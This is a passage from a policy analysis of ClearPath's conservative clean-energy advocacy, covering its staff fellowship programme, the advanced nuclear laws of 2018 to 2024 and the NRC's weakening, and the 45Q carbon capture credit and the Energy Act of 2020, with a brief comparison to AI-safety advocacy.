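Each July ClearPath also runs a career event that is open to other young people in the field. In 2025 the participants staged a mock congressional hearing on permitting and nuclear power, playing members and witnesses (Wiesemann and Carpenter 2025). In 2026 they rehearsed short introductions and tried them on staff from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, and from three of the small groups that promote conservative environmental policy (Furqueron 2026). Someone who likes this work can therefore move between several employers with an outlook similar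 to ClearPath's. Because aides leave Congress so quickly, that probably matters as much as the teaching.

### The word "climate" leaves the name

ClearPath launched the programme in March 2024 as the Conservative Climate Leadership Program and has since renamed it the ClearPath Conservative Leadership Program. ClearPath Action's *The Rundown 2024* (2024) still used the old name on 20 December 2024. A July 2025 ClearPath newsletter inviting young professionals to that summer's career event used the new one, so the change came in the first half of 2025 or very close to it. ClearPath doesn't seem to have announced the change or given a reason.

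An innocent explanation is that the new name includes the organisation's own and keeps the abbreviation CCLP. ClearPath has also been a little careless with the name, as some photo galleries on its website call the programme the "Congressional Leadership Program".

The word "climate" also disappeared from the programme's description. The old recruitment page was for people "passionate about climate and clean energy policy". The next version was for people looking for a career in "clean energy innovation". The current version, ClearPath's *Leadership Program*, adds "markets over mandates" and contrasts American ingenuity with "top-down mandates". ClearPath even changed a testimonial from Justin Witt, a former fellow. He originally praised "the Conservative Climate Leadership Program experience", but the same sentence, still in quotation marks and under his name, now praises the "ClearPath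 Conservative Leadership Program experience". The change is small, but it's bad practice unless Witt agreed to it. ClearPath missed a few places, including the biography of the programme's director, Dana Faught, which still has the old name on *Powering Your Energy Career*, a page about the career events.

The most likely reason is that Republicans took control of the White House and both chambers of Congress in January 2025. At the end of 2024, Harrell told subscribers that ClearPath looked forward to working with the "GOP trifecta". The programme supplies staff to Republican offices and hopes to supply them to a Republican administration, so it had little to gain from a name that some of those offices would dislike.

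The renaming also continued an older trend. An earlier advertisement for congressional fellows described ClearPath's mission as advancing conservative policies "to address climate change by accelerating clean energy innovation". By the 2024 launch, the mission was to reduce and remove global energy emissions. This means much the same thing to people who know why emissions matter, but it doesn't mention climate change, so people who would rather not discuss the subject can overlook the connection.

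Most of the programme stayed the same under the new name, including its director, its three types of placement and the one-year term for fellows. ClearPath still asked applicants for the communications fellowship to have "a strong understanding of climate science". The career event changed somewhat. In 2024 teams competed to design an electricity grid with the lowest possible emissions, and in 2026 the technical session covered data centres and their demand for power. One year's agenda doesn't prove much, because data centres had become the main topic in energy policy by then. Still, a young aide who joined in 2026 would have heard less about why emissions matter than one who joined two years earlier.

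### Where the alumni went

Ashley Higgins went from ClearPath to the Senate and back. She was a ClearPath fellow, and by July 2024 she was advising Senator James Lankford of Oklahoma on energy. That August she was one of the eight Senate aides on the academy's trip to Washington State. She later became deputy legislative director and energy adviser to Senator Dave McCormick of Pennsylvania, and in November 2025 ClearPath hired her as a director of government affairs. Another former fellow, Mallory Shaevsky, also worked on Capitol Hill and then joined ClearPath's government affairs team.

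Others went into industry. Grant Cummings, whom ClearPath lists among its team, was managing policy and federal government affairs at the oil company bp by 2024. Rich Powell went on to run the Clean Energy Buyers Alliance, an association of companies that buy clean power.

Two people with ClearPath connections took senior posts in the second Trump administration. In May 2025 the Department of Energy made Alex Fitzsimmons, a former ClearPath staff member, director of its office for cybersecurity and emergency response, according to a headline collected by ClearPath. ClearPath Action's *The Rundown* (2025) reported that in June the Senate confirmed Paul Dabbar, a former member of ClearPath's advisory board, as Deputy Secretary of Commerce.

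ClearPath can't take much credit for either man's career. Both had been officials at the Department of Energy in the first Trump administration, and they joined ClearPath when that administration ended or soon after. ClearPath gave them a way to stay involved in conservative energy policy while Democrats held the White House. That may help the group more than a training course would, because a former colleague in high office will at least agree to meet.

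### Did anyone's office change its mind?

The programmes have clearly helped some people find jobs, but it is much harder to show that they changed what a congressional office did. ClearPath selects for agreement at nearly every step. Applicants for the congressional fellowship must be committed to its mission, and the offices that take them must already favour its kind of policy. Cama described the recruits as young people "aligned with its priorities". If a host office then sponsors a bill on nuclear power, it might well have done so anyway.

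The testimonials don't settle the question either. Newt Gingrich, the former Speaker of the House, said that opening doors for young conservatives in clean energy "would have been unthinkable when I ran Congress". His comment is some evidence of how the party has changed since the 1990s, but it reveals little about the fellowship, which was only just starting. Two former Republican congressmen, Greg Walden and Ryan Costello, also endorsed it, but ClearPath lists both as part of its team, and Walden had joined its advisory board in 2021.

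A better clue is a January 2021 press release headed "Energy Act of 2020 Architect Rejoins ClearPath". If the headline is accurate, someone left ClearPath, had a large part in writing an important energy law and then came back, so ClearPath's people can end up helping to write major legislation. The headline is ClearPath's own publicity, though, and the lawmakers who employed this person presumably already wanted an energy bill.

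The programmes probably do more to increase what sympathetic offices can get done than to change what they believe. Mike Bloomquist, a former staff director of the House energy committee, pointed to a shortage of staff when he endorsed the fellowship, saying that Republicans "do not have enough young policy minds working on climate and energy issues". A congressman may like nuclear power but have no aide with the time to draft a bill. With a fellow for a year, that office might produce one. This would be a real achievement, and a much easier one than persuading a hostile office. But five fellows, or even 15, can help only a few of the 535 members of Congress this way, so it matters a good deal which committee or caucus they work for.

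ClearPath could test whether its fellows affect the energy bills an office sponsors. It knows which offices asked for a fellow and didn't get one, and it could compare the bills they sponsored before and after the placements with those of the offices that did. The numbers would be small and the answer rough, but it would still be more useful than testimonials to anyone thinking of copying the model, including the people who run a fellowship for conservatives in AI policy. Faison said in 2016 that ClearPath had tested its election adverts against a control group, so the idea wouldn't be new to his staff.

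## Advanced nuclear power: the laws of 2018 to 2024 and what has been built

Congress has probably given ClearPath more of what it wanted on nuclear power than on any other subject. Between 2018 and 2024 lawmakers passed three laws to help new kinds of reactor, none with more than a handful of votes against, and set up a programme to share the cost of the first ones. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that decides whether a reactor is safe enough to build and run, now reviews designs faster. But none of these reactors sells electricity yet, and by November 2026 critics were blaming the promoters of nuclear power for weakening the NRC.

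### Why nuclear power suited the argument

Unlike a wind farm, a nuclear plant needs the NRC's permission, usually once to build it and again to run it, and the company pays for the hours the agency spends on the review. The American Geosciences Institute (2018) noted that American plants rely on water-cooled technology from the 1950s. The NRC wrote most of its rules with those plants in mind, so anyone who wanted to cool a reactor with helium or molten salt had to work through requirements that didn't fit. A Republican could therefore help this form of clean energy by removing regulation.

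Foreign competition gave Republicans another reason to support advanced nuclear power. Harrell (2026, *Testimony of Jeremy Harrell*) told a House subcommittee that China and Russia sell reactors abroad along with state financing, fuel and long support contracts, which can tie the buyer to them for decades. He said more than 30 countries were considering new nuclear programmes. For years, Russia was also the only commercial supplier of the more highly enriched uranium that several new designs need, which was a problem for American developers.

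Senators did not have to accept climate science to support the 2019 law either. In comments in the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee's *Nuclear Energy Innovation and Modernization Act (NEIMA)*, they gave quite different reasons for backing it. Deb Fischer, a Nebraska Republican, liked that the bill "cuts federal red tape to keep our country competitive". Whitehouse, the Democrat, hoped new reactors would help with "the serious climate threats we face". Inhofe, the climate sceptic, talked about efficiency at the NRC. Faison had said that agreement on climate was unnecessary, and on nuclear power he was right.

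But he was right about a subject on which Republicans needed little persuading. Their party had been friendly to nuclear power for decades, while many Democrats and environmental groups had opposed it. Whitehouse and the other Democrats who came to support reactors because of climate change probably had to change their views more. The nuclear laws are therefore good evidence that the parties can vote together for different reasons, but weaker evidence that innovation framing changes Republican minds.

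### Three laws and a spending programme

The Nuclear Energy Innovation Capabilities Act dealt with research. Mike Crapo, a Republican from Idaho, led it with Whitehouse. Idaho has the main federal laboratory for reactor research, so Crapo had a local reason to support it. The Senate passed the bill without a recorded vote on 7 March 2018, the House did the same on 13 September, and President Trump signed it two weeks later.

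The *Nuclear Energy Innovation Capabilities Act of 2017* (Congressional Record, 2018) authorised a National Reactor Innovation Center to help companies build and test experimental reactors at federal sites. It also offered grants towards the NRC's review fees, and required the Department of Energy to open a research reactor, by the end of 2025 if practicable, that produces fast-moving neutrons for testing fuels and materials. The act set no funding amounts for these measures, though Congress approved a $121 million increase in nuclear research funding for 2019 at about the same time, according to World Nuclear News' *US nuclear innovation legislation makes progress*.

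The innovation centre's new test facility in Idaho was seven months behind schedule in May 2025, Harrell said, but was finished a year later, ahead of time. The fast-neutron reactor was not built by its deadline, and Congress stopped funding it in the 2022 budget. Lawmakers can easily authorise a project, but its funding has to be approved again every year.

The Nuclear Energy Innovation and Modernization Act required the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to explain its budget and fees more clearly, set targets for how long its reviews should take, and write new rules to suit reactors of any design. John Barrasso, a Wyoming Republican, introduced it with four other Republicans and three Democrats. The Senate passed it by voice vote on 20 December 2018, the House passed it by 361 votes to 10 the next day, and Trump signed it on 14 January 2019. The NRC finished the new rules in March 2026,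 seven years later, according to Nucleation Capital (2026), a firm that invests in nuclear start-ups.

Congress created the Advanced Reactor Demonstration Program in the spending bills for 2020, with $230 million, rather than in a separate vote. The Energy Act of 2020 later gave it a firmer legal basis. In October 2020 the Department of Energy picked two companies to build full-size plants, X-energy and TerraPower, which Bill Gates founded, and gave each an initial $80 million. The department planned to spend about $3.2 billion on the programme over seven years, with the companies paying at least half the cost of their plants. The 2021 infrastructure law supplied roughly $2.5 billion. The programme is by far the most expensive measure in this group for taxpayers, and it is hard to see how anyone would have built either plant without it.

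The ADVANCE Act again dealt with the NRC. Shelley Moore Capito, a West Virginia Republican, introduced it in March 2023 with Whitehouse and Tom Carper, a Delaware Democrat. The Senate put it into the annual defence bill, but it was dropped from the final version because House members were pushing their own nuclear bill, according to Capito's *How a nuclear bill became this Congress' first big energy win*. Supporters eventually attached it to a bill about grants for fire departments. The House passed the combined bill by 393 to 13 and the Senate by 88 to 2, according to Capito's *Signed Bipartisan ADVANCE Act to Boost Nuclear Energy Now Law*. President Biden signed it in July 2024.

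The act cut fees for companies applying with new designs, created a prize for the first to win approval, and made it easier to license very small reactors and reactors on the sites of old power plants (The Inter-Mountain, 2024). It also gave the NRC more freedom to hire and told the agency to rewrite its mission statement to promise that it would regulate efficiently and not limit nuclear energy unnecessarily. Ed Markey and Bernie Sanders were the only senators who voted no.

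### How much of this was ClearPath's doing

ClearPath lobbied on both the 2018 and 2019 laws, according to ProPublica's *Lobbying by ClearPath Action Fund for Conservative Clean Energy, Inc*. It also lobbied on the House and Senate energy spending bills for 2020, the year the demonstration programme began, and on the Nuclear Energy Leadership Act, which Congress later absorbed into the Energy Act. Its lobbyists included Zak Baig, who had run the staff of the committee that wrote the 2019 law, and a former chief of staff to John Cornyn, a Texas Republican who co-sponsored that law. Two others had worked for Harry Reid, the former Democratic leader. The disclosures list no bill later than 2022, so they don't show what ClearPath did on the ADVANCE Act.

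Many others were working on the same bills. The Senate committee collected praise for the 2019 law from eight outside bodies, including Rich Powell's. The others were the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's main lobby; the Nuclear Industry Council; an alliance promoting one type of reactor; the American Nuclear Society, which represents engineers and scientists; and three groups that want nuclear power mostly for climate reasons. Josh Freed of Third Way, a centre-left think tank among those three, called the law a step towards "a carbon-free future". None of the eight senators on the same page credits any outside group.

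ClearPath also tended to act with allies. In August 2023 it joined the Breakthrough Institute, the Clean Air Task Force and two others in pressing for a new rule on emergency planning at advanced reactors, according to Nuclear News' *Constellation wins landmark 10-year government electricity contract* (2025). The laws of 2018 to 2024 would probably have passed without ClearPath, since the industry, the Idaho delegation and a group of climate-minded Democrats supported them. ClearPath could add support from a Republican group that had no reactors to sell, and its staff knew the committees. That helps when a bill needs sponsors, but nobody has measured how much.

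ClearPath has moved closer to the nuclear industry. ClearPath Action's newsletter of April 2026 reports that Harrell sits on the board of the Nuclear Industry Council, and that the council's chairman, the former NRC commissioner Jeffrey Merrifield, sits on ClearPath's advisory board. House Energy and Commerce Democrats' *Nuclear Permitting Reform* (2026) lists four witnesses for the June 2026 hearing where Harrell testified: Harrell, Merrifield, the head of the Nuclear Energy Institute and an academic. Harrell's written introduction of himself and ClearPath Action doesn't mention the board seat. ClearPath had made the link public, but a committee member who took him for an independent voice would have been partly mistaken.

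### Permits, concrete and costs

On 29 September 2026 the NRC gave the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned power company, a permit to build a reactor at Clinch River, Tennessee. It is the first US construction permit for a commercial small modular reactor, which is much smaller than a conventional reactor and built as far as possible from standard factory-made parts. The Clinch River reactor would produce 300 megawatts, compared with about 1,000 for a conventional one. The review took 14 months, four fewer than the agency had scheduled, according to World Nuclear News' *First construction permit issued for BWRX-300 SMR in the US* (2026).

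TVA has not set a date to start building. It is still negotiating with its partners over who pays, and its chief executive said he wanted to ensure "the people of the Valley do not shoulder the costs" of a first-of-a-kind plant. TVA will also need a separate operating licence before it loads fuel, according to the NRC's announcement, *NRC Approves Construction of Nation's First Small Modular Reactor* (2026). Canada is already building the same model in Ontario.

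TerraPower is further along than X-energy. It broke ground in Wyoming in June 2024 and got its NRC permit in March 2026, the first for a commercial reactor in the United States that doesn't use water as its coolant. In December 2022 it delayed the plant's planned 2028 start by at least two years because its fuel was to come from Russia, which had invaded Ukraine. Congress has since banned Russian uranium imports, and the government has committed up to $2.7 billion to domestic enrichment plants. World Nuclear News reported that Bechtel, the engineering firm in charge of construction, stepped away from the project in September 2026. X-energy finished its environmental review for a site in Texas in May 2026.

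*Fission Impossible*, a survey of 22 active American reactor projects by Third Way, which wants them built, found that some were making real commercial progress but "many" were "treading water".

Cost is the most likely reason. The best-known American small reactor project before Clinch River was NuScale's, which was meant to supply a group of towns in Utah and nearby states. The NRC had certified an earlier version of its design, but the expected price of the electricity rose from $58 to $89 per megawatt-hour, even after subsidies. Too few towns signed up, and the partners cancelled the project in November 2023. The last large conventional reactors, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, received their NRC licence in 2012 but were finished seven years late, at more than twice the original budget. Licensing didn't cause NuScale's cancellation or most of Vogtle's delays and overspending.

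Harrell's own testimony suggests that regulation was not the only obstacle. He attributed the wave of plant closures around 2018 to cheap natural gas and to electricity markets that paid nothing extra for reliable, carbon-free power. He said the recovery was partly due to rising demand, much of it from data centres. The owners of three closed plants are now trying to restart them. In *Summary of Testimony*, Korsnick (2026), speaking for the Nuclear Energy Institute, credited the industry's new momentum to the ADVANCE Act along with tax incentives, spending on fuel plants and demonstration funding. ClearPath's reasonable reply is that investors commit money years before a plant earns any, so a slow or unpredictable review makes borrowing more expensive. Licensing is therefore one of several costs, and perhaps not the largest.

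### The orders of May 2025

Because progress under these laws was slow, President Trump signed four executive orders on nuclear power in May 2025. One directed the NRC to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months and to reconsider its limits on radiation exposure. Another directed the Department of Energy to get at least three test reactors to criticality, the point at which a nuclear chain reaction sustains itself, by 4 July 2026. The department, not the NRC, approves these test reactors.

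In June two start-ups, Antares in Idaho and Valar Atomics in Utah, met the deadline for bringing a reactor to criticality. R Street Institute's *Low-Energy Fridays* (2026) took this as proof that the NRC had been "a barrier" to new designs, and predicted that markets would now decide the industry's future. Freed (2026), in *Fostering a nuclear landscape to power America's next 250 years*, called the deadline noise. Freed's view is the stronger one, because a reactor can reach criticality at almost no power. Doing so shows that the physics works, which few people doubted, but not what the electricity will cost.

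The orders also probably don't explain all of the NRC's new speed, since practice can make a regulator faster even when the rules stay the same. In November 2024, before Trump returned to office, the agency approved a second test reactor for Kairos, a company building in Tennessee. It had finished the safety review nearly four months early and with about 60% less effort than it expected, largely because it had just reviewed a similar reactor.

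The orders changed who checks the reactors. The 2018 law had said that nothing in its new programme allowed anyone to skip an NRC licence for a reactor meant to prove its fitness for commercial use. In *Opening Statement as Prepared for Delivery*, Pallone (2026) complained that the Department of Energy was now marketing its test programme as a fast route to an NRC licence and had published none of the safety analyses. Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House energy committee, had negotiated the ADVANCE Act, so he is hardly an opponent of nuclear power. He said that nothing suggested a fault in the Antares reactor, but that outsiders had no way to know whether there was one.

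The NRC had lost nearly 500 professional staff since Trump took office, according to a figure from the June hearing quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Latta-Backed Bills Would Speed Nuclear Reactor Construction*. Third Way's *Trump Is Gutting the NRC. Nuclear Deployment Will Face the Consequences* describes an official on loan from the Department of Energy who worked inside the NRC without an NRC supervisor. It cites reports that he told staff he expected them to "rubber stamp" approvals.

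### A safety regulator or an obstacle?

In November 2026 the Committee to Bridge the Gap, a nonprofit that has worked on nuclear safety and waste since 1970, accused the whole pro-nuclear movement of having hidden ties to industry. Its *Glowing Reviews* traces the change in public opinion and policy to a network of investors, advocates and donors who met in Silicon Valley in 2014. It says that nine of the leading advocacy groups took in more than half a billion dollars between 2014 and 2024, of which at least $54 million went specifically to promoting nuclear power. Gates, Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen all hold large investments in nuclear companies and have tried to build support for the technology. The committee says that advocates often claimed an independence from industry that they didn't have, and that the network laid the groundwork for the "slashing of oversight" at the NRC.

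The executive summary doesn't name ClearPath, and neither do the headings of the funding tables and appendices, which single out the Breakthrough Institute and the Nuclear Energy Institute's grants to Third Way. *Bombshell Report Exposes Web of Secret Architects Behind Campaign* (The Nuclear Skeptic, 2026), an article on a website run by several groups critical of nuclear power, mentions the Clean Air Task Force but not ClearPath. Still, the general complaint would fit ClearPath to some extent, given the shared board members. ClearPath staff also sat on the Working Group on U.S. Nuclear Energy Dominance (2025) with the Nuclear Energy Institute and the reactor company Oklo.

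At the launch, Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a longtime critic of the industry, said the campaign had "directly led" to the gutting of the NRC. "Directly" is too strong, because the White House gave the orders and sent in the outsiders, and Third Way, which took the industry's money, attacked the result in public. The industry's witnesses at the June hearing also wanted the agency to stay independent.

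Supporters of the reforms answer that speed and safety are compatible, and that the industry needs a regulator people trust. Harrell called the NRC's reputation for rigour and independence one of America's "greatest competitive advantages" and said reform should not compromise safety. The NRC's chairman, Ho K. Nieh, told Congress in April that safety was still the agency's top priority (*Testimony of Ho K. Nieh*, 2026). Freed thought all five commissioners had put safety first in new designs while defending an understaffed agency. Pallone praised Nieh's openness. Many new designs should also be safer than old ones because they shut down without power or an operator, although someone competent has to check this.

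That answer covers ClearPath's stated position better than its habits. ClearPath Action's April newsletter described planned changes to environmental reviews, hearings and radiation standards as a way to "improve timelines, reduce costs and increase predictability". It didn't discuss whether the new radiation standards would limit people's exposure as well as the current ones. Harrell measured the NRC's progress in months saved and staff hours avoided, and said the executive order had "bolstered" the work of Congress. He also supported a bill under which the NRC's independent committee of safety experts would no longer review every licence application. Pallone objected that the draft would prevent the experts from commenting on an application unless the NRC asked, even if they thought their review was important.

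Some of these proposals are sensible. The law still requires a formal hearing on a reactor licence even when nobody objects to it, which Harrell said delays approval by six months on average. He also included a Democratic bill to make the Department of Energy publish its safety analyses in the package he supported, and argued for better pay for senior NRC managers. But the innovation framing treats every delay as a loss and offers no way to tell which delays were worthwhile. ClearPath's careful staff used it to produce mild reforms with Democratic votes. The same complaint about the NRC also helped an impatient White House justify much rougher treatment of the agency, and ClearPath, which had worked for years to build goodwill with Republicans, used little of it to object.

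This matters more for AI than the reactors do. Congress could trim the NRC's rules and still have a strong regulator, because the agency had half a century of expertise and the legal power to refuse a license. The United States has no agency that licenses advanced AI. People who present AI safety to conservatives as innovation would be asking for something like the NRC, or at least for safety checks before use, with an argument that conservatives have mostly used to reduce the NRC's control over reactors.

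## Carbon capture: the 45Q tax credit and the Energy Act of 2020

A company that builds a reactor can sell the electricity, but hardly anyone pays for captured carbon dioxide. In the Senate speech *Climate Change*, Whitehouse (2017) said this was why so little carbon capture was happening. Congress pays companies to store the gas, mainly through section 45Q of the tax code, and ClearPath supports this.

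### A payment for each tonne

Most carbon capture takes place at individual factories and power plants. Usually, the exhaust passes through amines, chemicals that bind to carbon dioxide, and heating the amines then releases the gas in a nearly pure stream. The heating uses a lot of energy, which is one reason capturing the gas costs more than emitting it. Direct air capture removes carbon dioxide from ordinary air, where it is far more dilute than in exhaust, so it costs even more.

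The operator then compresses the gas until it behaves like a liquid and injects it deep underground. *Carbon Capture Tax Credit* (2026), an audit by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), explains where it goes. A company can store the gas permanently in porous rock, where it fills the pores, dissolves in the surrounding fluid and eventually forms minerals, or an oil company can pump it into an ageing field to push out more oil, a process known as enhanced oil recovery. Some of the gas stays in the rock, and the company separates the rest from the oil and injects it again. A few companies turn the gas into products such as concrete, but most of the gas goes to oil recovery.

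Congress created 45Q in 2008 and capped it at 75 million tonnes in total, so a company planning a plant couldn't be sure that any credit would be left when the plant opened. The 2018 law removed the cap for new projects, raised the rates, and let each project claim the credit for 12 years. It also opened the credit to direct air capture. The 2022 Inflation Reduction Act raised the rates again and cut the minimum a power plant must capture from 500,000 tonnes a year to 18,750. Under that act, companies that owe too little tax to use the credit can sell it to others.

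The 2022 law kept a lower rate for oil recovery, and the 2025 budget law made the rates equal. The table shows the credit in dollars per tonne, using figures from GAO and the Congressional Research Service's *The Section 45Q Tax Credit for Carbon Sequestration* (2023).

| Source and use of the carbon dioxide | 2018 law (rate reached in 2026) | 2022 law | 2025 law |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Factory or power plant, permanent storage | 50 | 85 | 85 |
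| Factory or power plant, oil recovery | 35 | 60 | 85 |
| Air, permanent storage | 50 | 180 | 180 |
| Air, oil recovery | 35 | 130 | 180 |

Since 2022 a company has earned the full 45Q rate only if it pays the prevailing local wages and employs apprentices. Otherwise it gets a fifth of that rate.

Suppose a cement plant captures and permanently stores one million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, about what 217,000 cars emit. At $85 a tonne, its owner earns $85 million a year, or $1.02 billion over 12 years, not counting the inflation adjustment that starts after 2026. If the owner doesn't meet the wage rules, the total is $204 million. Under the 2022 law, the owner would have earned $720 million for sending the same gas to an oil field. The owner now earns $1.02 billion for doing so, and the companies involved can also sell the oil.

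### Coal companies and climate groups back the same bill

The 2018 change began as a bill called the FUTURE Act. Barrasso and Capito, Republicans from the coal states of Wyoming and West Virginia, sponsored it with Whitehouse and with Heidi Heitkamp, a Democrat from North Dakota, another coal state. A quarter of the Senate co-sponsored it, according to the Carbon Capture Coalition's *U.S. Budget Bill Includes Landmark Carbon Capture Tax Credit*. West Virginia Executive reported that Capito worked with Senate leaders to get it into a two-year budget deal, which President Trump signed in February 2018.

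Office of Senator Heidi Heitkamp's *Wide Coalition of Energy Industry, Environmental Groups, and Labor Organizations Praises Passage* lists supporters including the coal companies Peabody and Arch, the oil company Occidental, the United Mine Workers, a steelmaker, ethanol producers, and several climate groups. They wanted different things from the credit. Peabody's chief executive thought it could "expand markets for coal use over the long term". The AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, expected jobs. Clean Air Task Force's *CATF Statement on Passage of 45Q Legislation* (2018) called it one of the most important bills for cutting global warming pollution in two decades.

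Whitehouse was less excited, although he had helped to write the bill. When he introduced it, he told the Senate that it was small, "in some respects a gesture", and might not make much measurable difference. He said the sensible economic answer was a price on carbon emissions, which he had proposed in his own bill, but he was willing to accept the tax credit in the meantime.

ClearPath Action appears on Heitkamp's list, and the chief executive of Cloud Peak Energy, a coal company, thanked ClearPath along with about a dozen other groups and politicians. Faison praised the four senators and said further work of this kind would give the country "a much-needed technological edge over China". The lobbying disclosures that ProPublica collected don't list the bill, so ClearPath's part is hard to trace beyond its public support. The coal industry, the unions and a quarter of the Senate already backed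 the credit, so ClearPath was probably useful to the coalition but not decisive.

There is some evidence that the credit changed how Republicans talked. At a U.S. Senate hearing in 2019, Barrasso quoted the Clean Air Task Force's praise for the law as a way to reduce global warming pollution, and said America should reduce emissions. Inglis had predicted something like this, since a coal-state senator can more easily admit a problem when the remedy pays coal plants. But Barrasso had good reason to vote for the credit even if he cared nothing about the climate.

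### The Energy Act of 2020

Trump signed a second, broader law, the Energy Act, in December 2020. It set out the technologies the Department of Energy was to develop and how much the department could spend on them. The act covered nuclear power, batteries, geothermal energy and much else, but one of its largest parts was on carbon capture.

The Energy Act of 2020 authorised almost $7 billion over five years for capturing and removing carbon, according to the International Energy Agency's summary, *Energy Act of 2020 (CCUS provisions)* (2022). Thomas (2021) gives the details in *Congress Sets New Goals for DOE Technology Programs*, a report for the American Institute of Physics. Congress recommended raising the yearly budget for carbon capture from about $200 million to more than $1 billion. About half would go to demonstrations, with the aim of supporting six by the end of September 2025: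 two at coal plants, two at gas plants and two at industrial sites. The act also included money for smaller pilot projects, storage research, and prizes and a test centre for direct air capture. Lawmakers also gave companies two more years to start building projects that could claim the 45Q tax credit.

The act had taken five years to pass. According to ClearPath's account (Powell, Kersey and Nelson 2021), Lisa Murkowski, the Alaska Republican who chaired the Senate energy committee, got an earlier version through the Senate, but the House adjourned in 2016 before voting on the final text. A second attempt never reached the Senate floor. A third, which she wrote with Joe Manchin, a West Virginia Democrat, stalled in early 2020 in a dispute over an amendment on refrigerants. Negotiators then put the parts common to the House and Senate versions into a 5,000-page bill that also funded the government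 and paid for pandemic relief. ClearPath had lobbied on Murkowski's bill, and its disclosures also list the final one.

A Republican president signed the Energy Act partly because he could hardly veto the larger package that contained it. The act also suited his party, because nothing in its energy programmes required a company to emit less. Senator Joe Manchin's office summed it up as "innovation, rather than elimination". According to the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee's *Energy Act of 2020*, nearly 70 senators had sponsored or co-sponsored some part of it. Democrats settled for what they could pass. Thomas reported that Chuck Schumer, their leader in the Senate, called it a win in a "difficult political environment" but inadequate to the threat.

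An authorisation is also easy for a senator to support because, as with the nuclear programmes, Congress still has to approve the money each year. The Energy Act recommended $405 million a year for demonstrating new reactors, while the spending bill in the same 2020 package provided $250 million. Powell and his colleagues acknowledged the need for funding when they wrote that Americans would benefit from the act "once fully funded and implemented, of course".

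Much of the money came from the infrastructure law that 19 Republican senators voted for and President Biden signed in November 2021. According to the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Energy Program Impact on Recent Legislation* (2023), the law paid for carbon dioxide pipelines, capture demonstrations and direct air capture hubs, which are clusters of plants that share pipes and storage. The hubs got $3.5 billion and the demonstrations about $2.5 billion.

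Nelson (2021), writing for ClearPath, called the Energy Act the biggest climate bill in more than a decade and forecast that its programmes would cut carbon dioxide emissions by 1,400 to 2,500 million tonnes over 17 years. That is 80 to 150 million tonnes a year, or roughly 2 to 3% of current American emissions. This is a fairly small effect for such a major bill, even though the forecast comes from an advocate and assumes that Congress carries the act out.

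### Tonnes captured and projects cancelled

In September 2023 the United States had 15 carbon capture facilities, most of them at plants that process natural gas or make ethanol or ammonia, according to the Congressional Budget Office (2023). Capture is cheap at many of these plants because they already produce a nearly pure stream of carbon dioxide. Brookings, a Washington think tank, estimated that the 15 facilities together captured about 22 million tonnes a year, or 0.5% of national emissions.

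By March 2026 GAO counted 33 facilities, using the International Energy Agency's database. The two counts may define facilities differently, so the apparent doubling is probably inexact. Four of the 33 take carbon dioxide from the air. About half of the others send it to oil fields, though most of the planned projects are meant to store it permanently. Corporate claims for the credit more than tripled between 2019 and 2023.

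Carbon capture is still small worldwide, which matters because ClearPath's case depends on cheaper technology spreading to other countries. The Global CCS Institute (2025), which promotes carbon capture, put the world's operating capacity at 64 million tonnes a year in July 2025. That was 25% more than a year before, but less than 0.2% of the world's carbon dioxide emissions. The institute said the world would miss its capture goals even if every planned project opened.

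GAO couldn't say how much of the growth in American carbon capture 45Q caused. Oil companies have injected carbon dioxide since the 1970s, so the credit may sometimes pay them for injections they would have done anyway. No agency has the job of finding out. Forecasts of the credit's cost also differ widely. In 2022 Congress's tax committee expected 45Q to cost about $0.2 billion over five years, while the Treasury expected $2.4 billion over the same period.

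Carbon capture has done badly at coal plants, which Faison most wanted to clean up. Between 2010 and 2017 the Department of Energy spent $1.1 billion on nine large demonstrations, and GAO found that the coal projects generally did worse than those at other industrial sites, largely for economic reasons. Food & Water Watch (2025), a campaign group that opposes carbon capture, counted 11 large projects from those years and found only three still running in mid-2025. The best-known coal project, Petra Nova in Texas, opened in late 2016 with a $190 million federal grant. Its owner shut down the capture equipment in 2020 because it was no longer profitable, and it restarted in 2023.

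The grants were also vulnerable to cancellation. In May 2025, four months before the Energy Act's deadline for supporting six demonstrations, the Department of Energy cancelled 24 awards worth about $3.7 billion, most of them for carbon capture and for cutting industrial emissions. Later that year the administration ended another $7.6 billion in grants for clean energy projects of many kinds, in 16 states that had voted against Trump. It has since admitted in court that it chose which grants to end "based solely on the political identity of the grant recipient's state" (Walton, *Trump's 'vindictive' use of energy, other grants sparks backlash*, 2026; ABC News, *Trump administration admits grants for clean energy were canceled based on politics*, 2026).

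In April 2026 ClearPath Action reported that two direct air capture hubs, in Louisiana and Texas, would stay eligible for federal money after the department's review. Project Cypress in Louisiana is designed to remove up to one million tonnes a year. The South Texas hub, owned by an Occidental subsidiary, is designed to remove up to 30 million, more than all 15 American carbon capture facilities together captured in 2023. At $180 a tonne, a hub of that size would cost taxpayers $5.4 billion a year, so Congress is unlikely to pay for many of them.

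It is also becoming harder to check whether companies store as much carbon dioxide as they claim. In 2020 a Treasury inspector found that only three of ten taxpayers who had claimed more than $1 million in credits had the required EPA-approved monitoring plan. The IRS then tightened its rules. But in September 2025 the EPA proposed ending the reporting programme those checks rely on, and the IRS has had to prepare a substitute in which an independent engineer or geologist certifies the figures. Losing the government's count would be a serious weakness, because the credit is calculated per tonne. Companies that use the gas for oil recovery can generally follow an industry standard instead of getting an EPA-approved plan.

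### Did carbon capture delay the cuts that matter?

Critics also say the innovation frame steers Congress towards policies that fossil fuel companies can profit from, instead of the emissions cuts that matter. *Discourses of Climate Delay* (Lamb, Mattioli et al., 2020) classifies arguments that accept climate change is real but justify doing little about it. These include "no sticks, just carrots", the view that governments should reward good behaviour and never restrict bad behaviour. Others are that fossil fuels are part of the solution, that future technology will solve the problem, and that other countries' emissions are the ones to look at.

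ClearPath has used something close to all of these. But the paper allows that such arguments can be partly true and held in good faith, so matching a phrase to a category proves little. Faison was right about emissions in Asia, and he concluded that America should build things to sell there, which is more than an excuse for inaction. "No sticks, just carrots" fits much better, because ClearPath opposes the sticks.

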